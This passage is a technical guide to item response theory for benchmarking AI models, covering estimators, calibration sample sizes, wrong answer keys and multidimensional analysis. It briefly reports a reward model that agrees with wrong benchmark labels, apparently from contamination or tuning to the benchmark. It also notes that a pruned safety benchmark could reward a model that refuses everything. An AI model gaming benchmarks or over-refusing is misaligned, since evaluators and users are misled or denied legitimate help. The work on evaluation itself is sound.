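The choice of item response model also affects which items look informative. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted several such models to the answers of about 100 AI models on translated benchmarks and kept the half of the items with the most information at θ = 0. On grade-school mathematics, the halves chosen using the Rasch model and the 2PL typically shared about 57% of their items, compared with the 50% expected for two random halves. The 2PL and 3PL halves shared about 96%. On translated multiple-choice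 questions from MMLU, the 2PL and 3PL halves shared only about 74%, probably because guessing matters more there.

### What the models assume

The Rasch model, 2PL, 3PL and 4PL as written above all assume that one ability governs every item. Safety benchmarks can violate this assumption badly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that AI models with high ability on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to have low ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging the two scores partly cancels out what each benchmark measures.

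Capability benchmarks have a milder version of the problem. Luo and colleagues analysed 1,348 AI models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two 70-billion-parameter models in their data differ by only seven right answers, yet one is better at ordering adjectives and the other at a type of logic puzzle. They chose this pair as an illustration, and among so many models some pairs will differ this way by chance.

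The formulas also assume local independence, which means that once ability is known, the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on another. Questions about the same passage and near-duplicate questions can violate this assumption. If a benchmark contains ten exact copies of an item with a = 1, and an AI model always gives the same answer to the same question, the formula gives 2.5 units of information at θ = b and a standard error of 0.63. But the evaluator has only one distinct answer, which provides 0.25 units and a standard error of 2. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests checking for such pairs by looking for correlations between items that remain after the fitted model has accounted for ability.

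Finally, an item must have the same curve for every AI model, so that two models of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly. Luo and colleagues describe two variants of Mistral 7B that scored almost the same on a task about humorous misspellings of names. One did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. Across the whole benchmark, removing the estimated effect of such answer preferences moved two models with nearly equal total scores hundreds of ranks in opposite directions.

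Wording can have a similar effect. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) gave seven small open models about 20 versions of each question. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the versions by up to 15 points. On a rhyming task, the original wording lowered one model's score and raised two others'. These differences are systematic, though human testing treats such differences as random noise. θ therefore describes an AI model under a particular prompt and scoring method.

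AI evaluators can test these assumptions more directly than examiners of people can. A person remembers a question they have already seen, but an AI model can answer it a hundred times in separate sessions, and the share of passes estimates P. Under the Rasch model, the gap in log-odds between two AI models should be the same on every item. Under the 2PL, the gap can vary in size, but the same model should be ahead on every item. If the lead changes between items by more than sampling error allows, a single ability scale can't describe both models.

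### Ability versus average accuracy

Whether θ is a better measure than the share of right answers depends partly on which item response model is true. Under the Rasch model, the likelihood of a full row of answers is

exp(θ·Σxᵢ − Σxᵢbᵢ) / Π(1 + exp(θ − bᵢ)).

In the Rasch model's log-likelihood, ability θ and the answers appear together only in the term θ·Σxᵢ, where Σxᵢ is the number of right answers. On a complete test, that total therefore contains all the information about ability, and AI models with equal totals get equal estimates whichever items they passed. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a converse result. If the probability of a right answer, P, depends only on ability minus item difficulty, θ − b, and the total contains all the information about ability, then the curve must be the Rasch curve.

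Under the 2PL, the corresponding term is θ·Σaᵢxᵢ, which weights each right answer by the item's discrimination. Take four items with b = 0 and discriminations of 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Model X passes only the first two and model Y only the last two. Both score 50%, so the Rasch model puts both at θ = 0, but the 2PL puts X at 0.86 and Y at −0.86. The weights don't include difficulty, so when models answer all the same items, a model gets no extra credit for passing hard items instead of easy ones. Difficulty matters when the models have answered different items.

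Jo and Wilson argue that accuracy and θ rest on different theories of capability. Reporting accuracy treats capability as average performance over a set of equally informative questions, while item response theory treats capability as a hidden quantity that generates the answers. They don't think either theory is correct in general, and they want evaluators to state and defend the one they use.

In their demonstration, Jo and Wilson estimated both quantities for the seven open models on eight language and reasoning tasks. The rankings mostly agreed, but the ability estimates separated some models that accuracy couldn't, using fewer questions. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task but a lower ability on the sarcasm task. Jo and Wilson attribute the difference to the word-category questions being harder. But their method sets the scale by assuming that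 abilities have mean 0 and variance 1, so "harder" partly means that the other six models did worse. The example shows that accuracy and θ can diverge, but not which is closer to the truth.

The best argument for accuracy is that it has a plain meaning, the share of items a model gets right. If the items are software bugs that someone needs fixed, a bug that discriminates poorly still needs fixing, but the 2PL would give it little weight. Those weights, which come from the discrimination estimates, can also be unstable. Dhar and colleagues compared item rankings across 11 translations of the same mathematics questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement under the 2PL was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination. Noise doesn't seem to fully explain this, since estimates from two separate halves of the set of AI models agreed strongly within each language.

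Supporters of item response theory prefer estimated ability to accuracy because accuracy gives a mislabelled or irrelevant item the same weight as a good one, and changes whenever the mix of items does. They disagree about which model to use. The Rasch school wants benchmark builders to remove items that don't fit its model, because only then does a one-unit gap in ability produce the same gap in the log-odds of a correct answer on every item. Under the 2PL, the log-odds gap between abilities θ₁ and θ₂ is a(θ₁ − θ₂), which varies with the item's discrimination, a. Defenders of the 2PL reply that discriminations differ, and that discarding items to make them equal throws away useful data. Their position is more practical for shortening a benchmark, because the aim is to predict scores on the existing items, and an evaluator can check those predictions.

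Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that item parameters are hard to interpret and depend strongly on the AI systems and benchmarks used to estimate them, an objection that applies to both item response models. They instead had a language model rate 16,108 items on 18 written scales, such as how much logical reasoning an item demands, and estimated each AI model's abilities from its success at different levels of demand. An AI model's profile doesn't depend on how the others performed, but it does depend on the scales and the language model that applied them.

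## Estimating item properties from few models

An evaluator estimates an item's difficulty and discrimination from one column of the response matrix, which holds a single answer from each calibration model. Adding items to a benchmark doesn't add answers to the existing columns. *Recovery of two and three parameter logistic item characteristic*, a simulation study of human tests, found 500 test-takers and 30 items adequate for some uses of the 2PL. For high accuracy under the 3PL, about 1,000 test-takers and 60 items seemed necessary. The matrix for MMLU-Pro has 48 models, far fewer than either number of test-takers.

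With few calibration models, even an item's proportion correct, p, is uncertain. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/m) for m calibration models. With 12 models and p = 0.5, this is 14 percentage points, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true value from about 22% to 78%. With 400 models, the standard error is at most 2.5 points.

Zhou and colleagues fitted four parameters per item to 12 AI models' answers on 41,871 items. Twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only 2¹², or 4,096, different patterns, so more than 37,000 of the items must have the same pattern as another item. The answers provide no basis for assigning different parameters to items with the same pattern.

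### Errors in difficulty and discrimination

Under the Rasch model, P depends only on θ − b, so an answer gives the same amount of information, P(1 − P), about the item's difficulty as about the AI model's ability. If the abilities are known, the standard error of b is 1/√ΣP(1 − P), summed over the m calibration models, and can't be lower than 2/√m. Linacre's *Sample Size and Item Calibration [or Person Measure] Stability* gives a rule of thumb for human tests that fits this formula. Estimating a difficulty to within half a unit with 95% confidence takes 64 respondents if their abilities are well matched to the item's difficulty and 144 if they aren't, and Linacre suggests 100 for most purposes.

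Discrimination is harder to estimate because it depends on how the pass rate changes between weak and strong models. The table gives approximate standard errors for an item with a = 1 and b = 0 under the 2PL, when abilities are known and follow a standard normal distribution.

| Calibration models | Proportion correct | Difficulty b | Discrimination a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.4 points | 0.64 | 0.76 |
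| 48 | 7.2 points | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With 48 models, the 95% interval for the discrimination parameter *a* runs from about 0.25 to 1.75. An item at the top of that range has nearly 50 times the peak information of an item at the bottom.

Estimates from small samples are less accurate than these formulas predict. *Estimability before accuracy* simulated 2PL data with true discriminations up to about 2. With 40 test-takers, the largest discrimination estimate in each fit averaged 5.77, and the estimates' root mean square error was 1.29. With 200 test-takers, these fell to 2.64 and 0.36.

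Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, simulated 1,000 AI models on benchmarks of 200 to 5,000 items. The longer benchmarks gave better estimates of the models' abilities but hardly better estimates of the items' properties. When the researchers instead kept the items fixed and added AI models, the item estimates improved and the ability estimates stayed about as accurate as before.

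### What the estimators cost

The most direct method is to choose the abilities and item parameters that together make the response matrix most likely. This fails when every model that passes an item is stronger than every model that fails it. For example, if the five strongest of 12 models pass an item and the other seven fail it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of the item's discrimination, a, grows without limit.

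Marginal maximum likelihood, the standard method in human testing, assumes a distribution for ability, usually a standard normal φ(θ), and averages over it instead of estimating each ability separately:

L = Π over models ∫ [Π over items Pˣ(1 − P)¹⁻ˣ] φ(θ) dθ.

The usual algorithm for maximizing L is expectation-maximization. It uses the current item curves to calculate, for each AI model, the probability of each ability level on a grid. It then refits the item curves, counting each AI model at every ability level in proportion to those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

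This method can fail even with many AI models. Qu and colleagues ran a common implementation, the R package mirt, on the answers of 2,211 models from a public leaderboard. It worked on the two smallest benchmarks, which had 541 and 756 items, but did not converge on the other four, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items. They attribute the failures to items that nearly every model passes or fails, and to pairs of items with almost identical answers.

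Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of parameter sets, each slightly different from the last, and draws more likely sets more often. The spread of the draws measures the uncertainty in every parameter, but drawing enough sets for thousands of items can take a very long time.

Variational inference replaces the sampling with an optimization. It picks a simple family of distributions, often a separate bell curve for each parameter, and finds the member closest to the true posterior, the distribution that the data and prior assumptions imply. This is usually much faster, though separate bell curves tend to understate uncertainty. Reports of its accuracy conflict. *Fitting Bayesian item response theory models using deep learning* found low error and bias for both variational inference and a Monte Carlo method. In Qu and colleagues' simulations, the variational package py-irt was slower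 and clearly less accurate than the alternatives. The simulations mostly used py-irt's default settings, so its poor results may be due more to those settings than to variational inference in general.

Neural estimators train a network to output abilities and item parameters that predict the answers. They scale well, but Zhou and colleagues' estimator gives each parameter a single value with no error bar. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tries to add error bars.

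Qu and colleagues propose a faster alternative. At each step, their algorithm replaces the loss with a quadratic function that touches it at the current estimate and lies on or above it everywhere else, so lowering the quadratic can't raise the loss. Each update is then a simple least-squares problem. The algorithm updates the discriminations first, then the item intercepts, then the abilities. On the six leaderboard benchmarks, it ran 41 to 86 times as fast as the fastest competing method. In simulations, its accuracy was similar or better.

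That makes large matrices practical to fit, but fitting speed isn't the main bottleneck. Dhar and colleagues ran all 159 of their item response fits in under one CPU-hour, while collecting the answers took about 280 GPU-hours. A faster algorithm also can't reduce the sampling error from having few models. Qu and colleagues leave error bounds for their estimates to future work.

### Small and clustered sets of models

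In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural estimator. They generated artificial response matrices under three common item response models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks. Because they knew the true values, they could check how well each estimator recovered the AI models' rankings, their predicted performance and the items' properties. The study covered 18,000 simulated conditions.

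Classical estimators could become infeasible to run on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few AI models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Unreliable estimates are the more dangerous failure because the software still returns a full set of parameters. If anything, the simulations favor item response theory, since the artificial answers came from the kind of formula being fitted, while real answers also violate the theory's assumptions.

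A gap in the distribution of model abilities leaves item curves undetermined. Suppose half the calibration models are small, with abilities near −1.5, and the rest are leading models with abilities near 1.5. An item with a = 3 and b = 0 and another with a = 5 and b = 0.3 would both separate the groups almost perfectly, so their columns would look almost the same. But a new model at θ = 0 would pass the first item 50% of the time and the second 18% of the time.

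Evaluators can reduce this problem when they choose the calibration models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) divides a ranking of AI models into intervals, picks one model from each and adds a few from the top and bottom. Each model attempts each item up to 32 times. The paper then fits the item response model by Bayesian sampling and checks the fit with three diagnostics:

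- The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares separately started chains of draws, and is close to 1 when they agree.
- The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that the correlated draws are worth.
- Divergent transitions are steps at which the sampler's numerical approximation broke down.

All three can look perfect with 12 calibration models, because they test the computation, not the amount of data. The evaluator can better check whether there is enough data by repeating Jiang and colleagues' exercise on a small scale. The evaluator generates artificial answers from the fitted parameters, with the same number of AI models and the same spread of abilities, then estimates the parameters again from those answers. If the new item parameters differ widely from the original ones, the originals weren't reliable either.

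### What priors do

A prior is an assumption about which parameter values are plausible before seeing the answers. For a bell-shaped prior and a roughly bell-shaped error, the combined estimate is an average weighted by precision:

combined a = (prior mean/prior variance + estimate/SE²) / (1/prior variance + 1/SE²).

Suppose discriminations have a prior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the answers to one item give an estimate of a = 2.5. If that estimate has a standard error of 0.8, the combined estimate is 1.3. If the standard error is only 0.2, it is 2.2. The prior therefore shrinks extreme estimates mostly when few answers support them. The drawback is that if an item really is that steep, its discrimination will be underestimated.

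A prior on discrimination alone may not be enough. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted a 2PL to 15 AI models with a penalty that pulled discriminations towards 1. The discriminations stayed at or below 1.7, but the fit never converged. Abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2. The 2PL does not fix the unit of its scale, so the optimizer could make up for smaller discriminations by spreading out the abilities and difficulties. The Rasch model converged on the same data.

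Difficulty can also take extreme values when discrimination is close to zero. An item with log-odds of 0.05θ − 0.5 has a difficulty of 10, and one with log-odds of 0.02θ − 0.5 has a difficulty of 25. Yet at θ = 2, their predicted pass rates are 40% and 39%. Takayama and Shimizu found this problem on MMLU, where a few nearly flat items dominated the average error in difficulty. An evaluator can avoid such false alarms by comparing fitted curves instead of difficulties.

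### How selection favours lucky items

Choosing the items with the highest estimated discriminations favors items whose discriminations were overestimated. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of this effect for N equally good options whose estimates have error σ. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by σ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This expected maximum is about 3.2 for N = 1,000.

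If 1,000 items all have a discrimination of exactly 1, and an evaluator estimates each from 48 models with a standard error of 0.38, the highest estimate will be about 2.2. The 100 highest estimates will average about 1.67, so the evaluator will calculate a peak information of about 0.70 for each of those items, when the true value is 0.25. For a target model whose ability matches the difficulty of these 100 items, the standard error of the ability estimate will appear to be 0.12 when it is actually 0.20.

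Selection still has some value because real items differ in discrimination. If the true discriminations have a standard deviation of 0.4, the 100 items with the highest estimates have an average estimate of 1.97 but an average true value of 1.51, so about half of their apparent advantage is luck.

Adaptive health questionnaires carry the same risk. In *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test*, the estimated discriminations correlated at 0.82 with their own standard errors, so the items that looked most useful tended to have the least certain estimates. The risk grows as the selected share of items shrinks, and a shortened benchmark may keep only 1%. In that questionnaire, though, penalizing the top items for their uncertainty would barely have changed their ranking.

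Treating item estimates as exact also makes ability estimates look too precise, as *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* explains. Takayama and Shimizu found that, for 22 AI models on MMLU, the typical standard error of ability rose from 0.175 with the item parameters held fixed to 0.239 when they included the uncertainty in those parameters.

van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, propose cross-validation as a remedy. A benchmark builder can apply the idea by choosing items with half of the calibration models and re-estimating their parameters with the other half. The second estimates don't carry the lucky errors that got the items selected, but each half has only half as many answers per item.

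### Using answer probabilities

If calibration models are scarce, another option is to get more information from each answer. On a multiple-choice question, some AI models reveal the probability they assign to each option. Takayama and Shimizu use the probability of the correct option, q, in place of the right-or-wrong score x. An answer then contributes

q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P),

and its pull on the ability estimate is a(q − P), the same expression as before with q in place of x. The method doesn't require q to follow any particular distribution, only that it equals P on average. Because q lies between 0 and 1, q² is never larger than q, so the variance of q can't exceed P(1 − P), the variance of a right-or-wrong answer.

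One set of simulations used 100 items and started with 100 AI models that gave right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models that gave probabilities reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. When the starting models gave probabilities instead, adding models with right-or-wrong answers at first made the item estimates worse, because the method gives these noisier answers the same weight as the probabilities.

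The size of this gain depends on an assumption about noise. At P = 0.5, the simulated probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.5 for right-or-wrong answers. Takayama and Shimizu based the 0.11 partly on how much a model's probabilities fluctuate when someone repeats the query. But an AI model can also be confidently wrong about a question it should pass given its ability, and it will be just as wrong the next time. Repeating the query reduces the random part of the model's answers but doesn't add a new respondent, so the gain is probably smaller on real benchmarks.

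They also tried the method on MMLU, combining probabilities for about 6,500 AI models from one leaderboard with right-or-wrong answers for 79 from another. Among the 22 models on both leaderboards, the typical standard error of ability was 0.126 with probabilities alone and 0.502 with right-or-wrong answers alone. Using both kinds of data gave the 0.175 mentioned above, which is worse than probabilities alone.

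Right-or-wrong answers also gave systematically higher ability estimates than probabilities did. The main reason is probably that a model putting 60% on the correct option of every question has an average q of 0.6, but gets every question right if it always picks the most likely option. When Takayama and Shimizu converted the probabilities into picks, most of the gap in overall accuracy disappeared. The method therefore works best when all the calibration data are probabilities from one protocol. That rules out many commercial models, which don't reveal probabilities, and reasoning models that work through a problem before they answer.

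### Artificial respondents and predicted difficulty

Another way to get more responses to each item is to train additional models to answer it. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, fitted item response models to the answers of artificial crowds of neural networks on two language tasks. *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (2024) describes how to make the networks in such a crowd differ widely in ability by training each on a different part of the training data, with some labels deliberately flipped.

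Training hundreds of models is practical for small classifiers, but for large language models it would cost far more than a shortened benchmark saves. Cheap existing models could be used instead, but if all of them fail the hard items, their answers provide almost no information about how those items separate leading models. Fine-tuned copies of one model also provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. The estimated difficulties also depend on which models answered the items. Lalor and colleagues found items whose difficulty for neural networks didn't match what people would expect.

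Researchers have also used language models in place of human respondents. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) added models' answers to those of a small human sample. Takayama and Shimizu's summary says this had some benefits. They also report that the models covered a narrow range of proficiency and that the results depended on how the synthetic answers were added.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found a similar narrowing in an attitude survey. It had 31 language models imitate 30 real respondents. For 29 of the models, answers to a question about disliking change varied less from person to person than the real respondents' answers did. A narrower spread makes estimates of discrimination less precise. For the item in the table above, halving the standard deviation of ability from 1 to 0.5 makes the standard error of the discrimination parameter *a* about 1.7 times as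 large.

An evaluator can also borrow information from similar questions instead of adding respondents. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) uses a language model, Llama 3 8B, to convert each question's text into 4,096 numbers, then fits a linear formula that predicts difficulty from them. On questions left out of the fitting, the predicted difficulties performed almost as well as conventional estimates on measures of model fit and ability estimation. But an evaluator can't detect a wrong answer key from the question's text alone, so a mislabelled question will get the difficulty of a correctly labelled one until models have answered it.

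## Items that low discrimination would remove

With enough calibration models, an evaluator can measure an item's discrimination accurately and still not know why it is low. The invented pass rates below show how similar the possible causes can look.

| Problem with the item | Weakest third of models | Middle third | Strongest third | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | 40% | 25% | 5% | Correct the key and rescore the stored answers |
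| Ambiguous question | 50% | 50% | 50% | Rewrite it, or drop it from the full benchmark |
| Too easy | 97% | 99% | 99% | Leave it out of the ranking, but keep some such items to check reliability |
| Too hard | 0% | 1% | 2% | Keep it for stronger models |
| Different skill | 50% | 50% | 50% | Compare it with other items on that skill |

The ambiguous question and the question about a different skill have identical rows, so an evaluator has to read them to tell them apart.

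Faulty items need fixing in the full benchmark, not just in the subset. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong answer keys. A strong model that passes 90% of the sound items and 10% of the faulty ones scores 86% on the full benchmark, but would score 90% on a subset without faulty items. A weak model that passes 40% of both kinds scores 40% on either. Cleaning only the subset adds an error to the estimated full-benchmark score, and the error grows with ability.

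### Wrong keys and ambiguous questions

In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues analyzed SQuAD 2.0 and allowed discrimination to be negative. They inspected 60 items, ten from each of six groups, such as the hardest items and those with the most negative discrimination. Items with negative discrimination were much more likely to contain errors. But the three authors who judged the items often disagreed about which were correct, flawed or wrong, and their agreement was 0.344 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

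One of their models also estimated each item's ceiling, the upper asymptote d. One question with a low ceiling asked for two types of Turing machines. The answer key left out five types, and the scoring accepted only a single unbroken stretch of text, problems that a stronger system can't overcome.

Land and Bikel used the ceiling to search for wrong keys on a much larger scale. Their 20,986 items came from seven benchmarks. Four of these (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) ask which response to a prompt is best. The other three are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K. The answers came from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, including six reward models, which score other models' responses, usually for use in training.

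Land and Bikel fitted the data in two stages because wrong answer keys can distort the ability estimates used to detect them. They first estimated the models' abilities from the 16,300 items with an item-rest correlation above 0.2, using a simplified formula with the ceiling fixed at 1. They then held those abilities fixed and fitted a four-parameter curve separately to each of 19,164 items, including those left out of the first stage.

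A wrong key should give an item a low ceiling, but the estimated ceilings made a poor ranking, because 12,357 of them were above 0.999. The fitting could also settle on the wrong curve, and one mislabelled item got a ceiling of 0.73. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice more, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0. With d = 1 the curve rises with ability. With d = 0 the formula becomes

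P = c / (1 + exp(a(θ − b))),

which falls from c towards zero as ability rises. Their indicator is

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1),

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per AI model. A positive value means that the falling curve fits better.

| Items ranked by | Wrong keys in the first 100 | Wrong keys in the first 200 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced ceilings, Δℓ | 98% | 95% | 0.84 |
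| Failures among the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% | 0.76 |
| Low estimated ceiling d | 95% | 87% | 0.70 |
| Low item-rest correlation | 98% | 88% | 0.69 |
| Low discrimination in a 2PL | 95% | 72.5% | 0.64 |
| Failures among all models | 80% | 73.5% | 0.53 |

*Average precision is 1 if every item with a wrong key ranks above every sound item. These figures leave out items judged to be ambiguous.*

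The item-rest correlation, which needs no model fitting, was as good as the forced ceilings for the first 100 items. An evaluator with time to inspect only 100 items could use it instead.

Removing every item with an item-rest correlation of 0.2 or less would cut 2,864 items from Land and Bikel's data, but the forced-ceiling test flagged only about 30% of them. On the three factual benchmarks, this cutoff would remove 161 items, while the test flagged only 32 in total. This suggests that the most negative correlations mostly came from wrong answer keys, but that most correlations near zero did not.

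Many of the errors came from older datasets. A GSM8K question asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer key lists 150, and the correct answer, 240, isn't among the options, so changing the key can't fix the item. When a physics question about a hawk dropping its prey was converted to MMLU-Pro's ten-option format, 198.7 metres was marked correct instead of 209.1, and the mistake carried over to JudgeBench. Other items had no single best answer. The flagged MATH items that Land and Bikel reviewed all had two options that meant the same thing, such as 20 and 20%.

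The 95% figure depends largely on an AI judge. GPT-5.4 read arguments from strong models for and against each key, then decided whether the key was right. Land and Bikel also reviewed the top flagged items by hand and found that the judge sometimes endorsed the key of an ambiguous item. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of items, but this doesn't rule out a bias that all strong models share.

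Such a bias matters most for RM-Bench, which supplied 596 of the 874 flagged items. To test whether reward models prefer style to substance, its hard items pair a short response with a longer, polished one that contains a planted error. Strong models that choose the longer response may have the bias that the benchmark is meant to detect. But in many items the short response is plainly useless. In one, it only restates a programming task in a sentence, while the supposedly worse response contains a working program.

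The test can also flag sound items. On a difficult question, weak models may sometimes guess right, while stronger models all choose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel suspect this happened with six of the 165 GPQA Diamond items. They assumed that all the GPQA answer keys were correct, since only experts could judge them.

The method doesn't need as many as 114 models. With 29 models spread over the same range of ability, 90% of the first 100 items had wrong keys. With 15 models the figure was 85%, and with seven it was 71%.

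### Models that agree with wrong keys

Items with wrong answer keys can also help detect models with suspicious scores, because a model that judges responses on their merits should usually disagree with those keys. On the preference benchmarks, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers.

Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. The model may have seen the labels by accident, since its training data included 40 million pairs of responses from public preference datasets. Or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, either through synthetic training data or when choosing which version to release. The developers haven't released the training data, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

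Rodriguez and colleagues saw a similar pattern on SQuAD. Items with low discrimination were hard for every system they examined except one, which they describe as overfit. Evaluators who find faulty items should therefore exclude them from the score but keep a record of them.

### Items too hard for current models

If every model fails an item, the response matrix doesn't show whether the item is broken or just hard. Land and Bikel found 27 items for which no text-generating model gave the keyed answer. They inspected these items and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be ambiguous.

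On other benchmarks, an item that every model fails can still be valid. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine puzzles and scored zero on 11 of the 17 task types. The six models also tended to solve different puzzles, so most of the items would have low or undefined correlations. A discrimination filter would remove those items even though people can solve nearly all of them.

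The human scores are good evidence that those puzzles are sound, but such evidence is hard to get for expert-level questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic benchmark, and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A hard benchmark can therefore contain both items that models fail because they are difficult and items that models fail because the answer key is wrong. The models' answers can help distinguish the two. If strong models give many different wrong answers, the item is probably hard, but if they all give the same one, the key is worth checking.

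Items that no model passes yet are worth keeping if they are sound, because they will separate future models. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a test whose items are one-third easy, one-third medium and one-third very hard. The best system does well on the easy and medium items but not on the very hard ones, so a challenger can't reliably overtake it without starting to pass the very hard items. An evaluator can leave such items out of today's subset to save money, as long as the calibration data stays available and someone retries a few of them on each new generation of models.

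### Items that measure a different skill

An item can also have a low item-rest correlation because few other items measure the same skill. Suppose a benchmark has 80 reasoning items and 20 coding items, and the two skills are unrelated across models. Any two items on the same skill correlate at 0.2, and any two on different skills correlate at zero. If all the items have the same variance, each reasoning item has an item-rest correlation of about 0.42, but each coding item has only about 0.10. A cutoff of 0.2 would remove every coding item, even though each one correlates at 0.41 with the total score on the other 19. In practice, skills are usually related, which makes the effect weaker.

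In September 2026, the nonprofit research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a method for finding such items. It fits a multidimensional item response model to the answers of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It doesn't use the benchmarks' labels, so it groups questions only by which language models pass them.

Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and they reappeared when Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch. This isn't very surprising, since six of the benchmarks test reasoning and the other ten come from a safety suite. The more useful results are the exceptions:

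- BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, but its scores followed reasoning much more closely than safety. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who is who.
- WMDP tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and counts a failure to provide it as the desired result. AI models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower.
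- HarmBench's standard and contextual requests for harmful help followed safety, while its copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, did so much less.
- WildJailbreak's harmful prompts followed safety more closely, while its harmless prompts, which test whether a model refuses too often, followed general reasoning.

If an evaluator pooled WMDP with reasoning benchmarks and fitted a single ability, many WMDP items would probably have negative discriminations. Their scoring works as intended, so reversing their answer keys would be a serious mistake.

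Pruning WildJailbreak could change which behaviour it rewards. An evaluator who kept only the items that best discriminate on safety would probably drop most of the harmless prompts, and a model that refused everything could then get a nearly perfect score. Similarly, a pruned HarmBench could lose its copyright questions and still have an excellent reliability coefficient.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) gives some independent support to the finding about HarmBench, since its main model of the benchmark has separate dimensions for standard, contextual and copyright items. But an item that depends on two skills at once would complicate any analysis that assigns each benchmark a single ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks this way and warn that such items could distort their results.

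A statistical link to reasoning also doesn't prove that a question requires reasoning, because developers who build stronger models may also train them differently on safety. In the Hugging Face version of *BenchMIRT*, Wiggers reports that the method predicted held-out answers with 79% accuracy, against 70% for a prediction based on benchmark averages, which suggests that the dimensions capture something real. However, all the models predate March 2025, and newer ones may show different patterns.

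*Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark builders measure only the phenomenon of interest and use a representative dataset. Removing low-discrimination items can help with the first aim but hurt the second. For example, removing BBQ questions that are mainly reading puzzles might make BBQ a better test of bias, but removing WildJailbreak's harmless prompts would make it a worse test of safe behaviour. To protect coverage, an evaluator can set each category's share of the subset in advance, then compare items only within the same category.

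### Easy items and unreliable models

Items that nearly every model passes add almost nothing to a ranking, but they can show whether a strong model fails at simple tasks, which matters to someone who wants to run it unattended. A single run of each item is a poor way to detect such failures, because a model that fails an item one time in 50 will usually pass it and get a 1 in the response matrix.

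*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring these failures. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four attempts.

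For one question with c correct answers out of six, the chance that four runs drawn without replacement are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With one failure in six, ordinary accuracy is 83%, but this chance is only 5/15, or 33%. The family score multiplies the results for the four questions.

| Model | One run | Four runs of one question | Sixteen runs across a family |
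|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

*Average chance of getting every answer right. The first five models have the highest family scores, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranks 12th.*

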